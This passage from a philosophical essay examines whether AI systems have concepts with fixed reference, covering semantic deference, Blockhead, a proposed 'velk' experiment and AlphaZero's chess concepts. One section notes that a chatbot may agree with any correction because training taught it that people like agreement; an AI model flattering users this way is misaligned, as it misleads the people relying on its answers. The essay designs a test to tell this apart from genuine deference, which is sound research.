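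Suppose a user writes "In this conversation, call every tree with toothed leaves an elm", and the model then calls a beech an elm. Its dispositions in the conversation fit the class of trees with toothed leaves. But a person who followed the same instruction wouldn't lose her concept of elms. She would still know which trees were really elms, and would say so if the user withdrew the instruction. If the model does the same, it is reasonable to say that the prompt changed what it used the word for but not what its internal state for elms refers to. If the model can no longer tell elms from other trees with toothed leaves, it may have no such state in that conversation.

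Many systems now combine several models with software that gives them memory and tools. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the base model, a planning component, or the temporary state of the whole system does the representing. They suggest that different components may get their content from different histories. The CoinRun agent supports this, because even in that small agent the actor and the critic had different dispositions. If they are right, it may often be a mistake to ask what *the system's* concept refers to, because its components may differ in what they refer to.

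### Sharing concepts through language

A network's own dispositions might not need to single out elms if the network could rely on people who recognise them. The wolf classifier can't do this because it receives only photographs, with no information about how anyone uses the word "wolf". When developers correct its labels and retrain it, they change the network from outside, and it doesn't respond to them as users of a word.

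In *Sharing Our Concepts with Machines* (2021), Butlin argues that chatbots could have our concepts even if they interact with the world only through text. Following Putnam and Burge, he holds that a person's concept can get its content from a word they only partly understand, and he treats a chatbot's lack of perception as another kind of partial understanding. In Burge's example, a patient can have a false belief about arthritis because he speaks a language with a word for it. A chatbot that uses our language could have a concept of arthritis in the same way.

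On Butlin's view, sharing a language with us can give a system's states the same reference as ours, but only if the system already has states that represent things in the world. He holds that language models such as GPT-3 can't understand human languages, because they perform only linguistic tasks. A chatbot may have a task that concerns something else, such as booking a table at a restaurant. This distinction was easier to draw in 2021 than it is now, since most chatbots are language models with further training and many can use tools, but the requirement behind it still matters.

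Burge's patient also treated his doctor's use of "arthritis" as relevant to whether he had been right, and it would help to know whether chatbots do anything similar. If a chatbot's state for elms responds equally to beeches, and no information about how people use "elm" would change this, it is hard to see why the state should refer to elms just because the word does. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the whole strategy because they don't think deference can replace the intentions that a chatbot lacks.

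Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, call for more experiments on the internal mechanisms of language models. They start from Blockhead, an imaginary machine that Ned Block described in 1981. It behaves just like a person but only looks up its answers, because programmers have stored a suitable reply to everything anyone might say to it. Millière and Buckner suggest treating "this model is a Blockhead" as the hypothesis to refute. They argue that language models are more than Blockheads because they can also combine patterns from their training text in new ways.

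Blockhead is also a problem for any account on which dispositions to accept correction are enough for deference. It would apologise to the botanist and stop calling the beech an elm, as a person would. But it would do so because a programmer foresaw the correction and wrote the reply, so any deference seems to be the programmer's. To exclude Blockhead, an account must require that the disposition work through a state that responds to how others use the word and then guides later uses. This requirement concerns mechanisms, not intentions, and experiments could test whether a model meets it.

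### Telling deference from agreement

A chatbot that says "You're right, that isn't an elm" may be deferring to an expert, or it may have learned in later training that people like agreement. Its output could be the same in both cases. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026), a preprint, notes that people have asked similar questions about animals and infants. A good test would vary who makes the correction and keep everything else the same.

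It would be a bad idea to use "elm" or "arthritis", since a model's training text probably includes many discussions of Putnam and Burge. Millière and Buckner describe this general problem as data contamination, which occurs when the training text contains the question that is supposed to test the model. The experimenters could instead write several hundred documents in which foresters use a new word, "velk", for one kind of tree. So many documents are necessary because people in experiments with invented words often have to guess what the experimenters mean by them, and a model might do the same. After the model has read the documents and called a certain tree a velk, it receives one of these messages:

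| Message | A model that defers to foresters' usage | A model that agrees with anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Foresters don't call trees like this "velks" | Withdraws what it said | Withdraws what it said |
| A visitor who has never heard the word before says the tree isn't a velk | Doesn't change its answer | Withdraws what it said |
| A famous heart surgeon, who knows nothing about trees, says it isn't a velk | Doesn't change its answer | Withdraws what it said |
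| A forester says it isn't a velk, but is obviously joking | Doesn't change its answer | Withdraws what it said |

The messages should be equally polite and confident, and the model should have equally good evidence for its original answer in each case. The relevant measure is how much more often it accepts the foresters' usage than the other corrections. The model is mostly just agreeing if it accepts the foresters' correction 95 per cent of the time and the visitor's 90 per cent, but not if the figures are 90 and 15 per cent.

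As in a test of semantic deference in people, the message about foresters must not contain any new information about the tree. The experimenters should then ask the model whether its original statement was false or foresters use the word differently. If the model answers that it was false, they could test whether it is merely saying so by checking whether it now classifies other trees correctly, and whether the change persists when the visitor insists that the model was right the first time.

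The same materials would allow a version of Twin Earth. Two copies of a model could read documents that describe velks in identical words, but the trees that foresters named "velks" would belong to one species in the first set and to a different, identical-looking species in the second. Each copy would learn only later which species its own foresters had been naming, and would then classify a tree of each kind. If the copies gave opposite answers and each said that its answer matched what "velk" had referred to all along, they would have the dispositions that the refined account attributes to Oscar and his counterpart.

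A positive result would support the claim that a model defers in the dispositional sense. It wouldn't show that the model intends to defer, but the dispositional account doesn't require that intention. If the model made the old mistake again in a new conversation, the deference would belong to the earlier conversation and not to the model's standing concept, unless that concept already came from training text in which people used the word correctly.

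### Concepts with no word

Deference can't fix the reference of a concept that nobody has a word for. AlphaZero learned chess without studying any human games, so if it has concepts that no chess player has, human usage can't fix what those concepts refer to. Schut and colleagues looked for such concepts and tried to teach them to people. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that is useful for a task and contains nothing irrelevant to that task.

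AlphaZero chooses a move by looking ahead along many possible lines of play. Schut and colleagues assumed that it often prefers one line to another because of some concept, and that this concept corresponds to a vector *v* in the network. Let *z⁺(t)* be the network's activity at step *t* of the line it chose, and *z⁻(t)* its activity at the same step of a line it rejected. For a concept that the chosen line promotes, they looked for the *v* that

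*minimises the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, subject to v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) at every step t.*

The inequality requires the concept to be at least as present along the chosen line as along the rejected one. Keeping the entries small makes most of them zero, which removes what is irrelevant. If AlphaZero chose the line to *avoid* something, the inequality is reversed.

Many of the resulting vectors stood for familiar ideas or worked in only one position, so Schut and colleagues filtered them. For each concept, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that usually chose different moves in the relevant positions, trained it on examples of the concept, and checked whether it improved on new examples. This excluded 97.6 per cent of the concepts. They then compared how well they could reconstruct each remaining vector from the network's activity during AlphaZero's own games and during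 human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction, which excluded 27.1 per cent of the remainder.

Four grandmasters then tried puzzles based on the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Their scores rose from 0 to 42 per cent, from 33 to 58, from 25 to 42, and from 38 to 44. Each player had only 12 to 16 puzzles at each stage, so the smallest improvement amounts to a single puzzle. Schut and colleagues had compared the student networks with others that studied random positions, but they didn't make a similar comparison for the grandmasters, whose scores may have risen partly because they were getting used to AlphaZero's style. Still, one player initially solved none of the four puzzles for a concept, then solved two of the four new ones.

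That concept involves improving the position of one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to a square where a pawn can attack it, and then retreats. The grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to its final square. The detour tempts the opponent to advance the pawn, which weakens his king's defence and makes a later queen sacrifice possible. Players already knew about provoking pawns in this way, but Schut and colleagues think that combining it with this kind of sacrifice may be new. "Improving one's pieces while restricting the opponent's" is therefore only a rough description, since it also fits many unrelated plans.

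What the concept refers to must depend on AlphaZero's dispositions or its history. Training kept whatever helped it to win, and the rules of chess determine who has won. People wrote the rules, but nobody intended AlphaZero to have this concept or labelled any examples of it. If the state leads AlphaZero to choose a plan that loses by force, the state has failed by a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the position. This is probably the clearest case of a standard of correctness without an intention to refer. The standard doesn't completely determine what the state refers to, because some features of a position may always have occurred together in AlphaZero's games, as the wolves and the snow did. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the contents of such systems may also be partly "alien", matching no human concept.

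Schut and colleagues looked only for concepts that correspond to a single vector, and kept only those that a student network can learn. Another method might have found different concepts in AlphaZero. But the choice of method affects which of AlphaZero's states people notice, not what those states respond to or why training kept them.

Once people notice such a state, they can start to defer to it. The grandmasters might introduce a word for the kind of plan that AlphaZero's state favours, and then use AlphaZero's choices to settle difficult cases. Their word would get its reference from a program that wasn't deferring to anybody. The study already treats AlphaZero as the authority in one respect, since it counted an answer to a puzzle as correct only if it was AlphaZero's move. One grandmaster rejected a pawn advance because his opponent could reply by moving a rook to protect his extra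 material. AlphaZero preferred the advance and rated the rook as badly placed there. Schut and colleagues take the grandmaster's answers as evidence that he hadn't learned the concept. But if a longer analysis showed that the advance was a mistake, he would have been right to reject it, and players who wanted a word for plans that work would have a reason to stop deferring to AlphaZero about that position.
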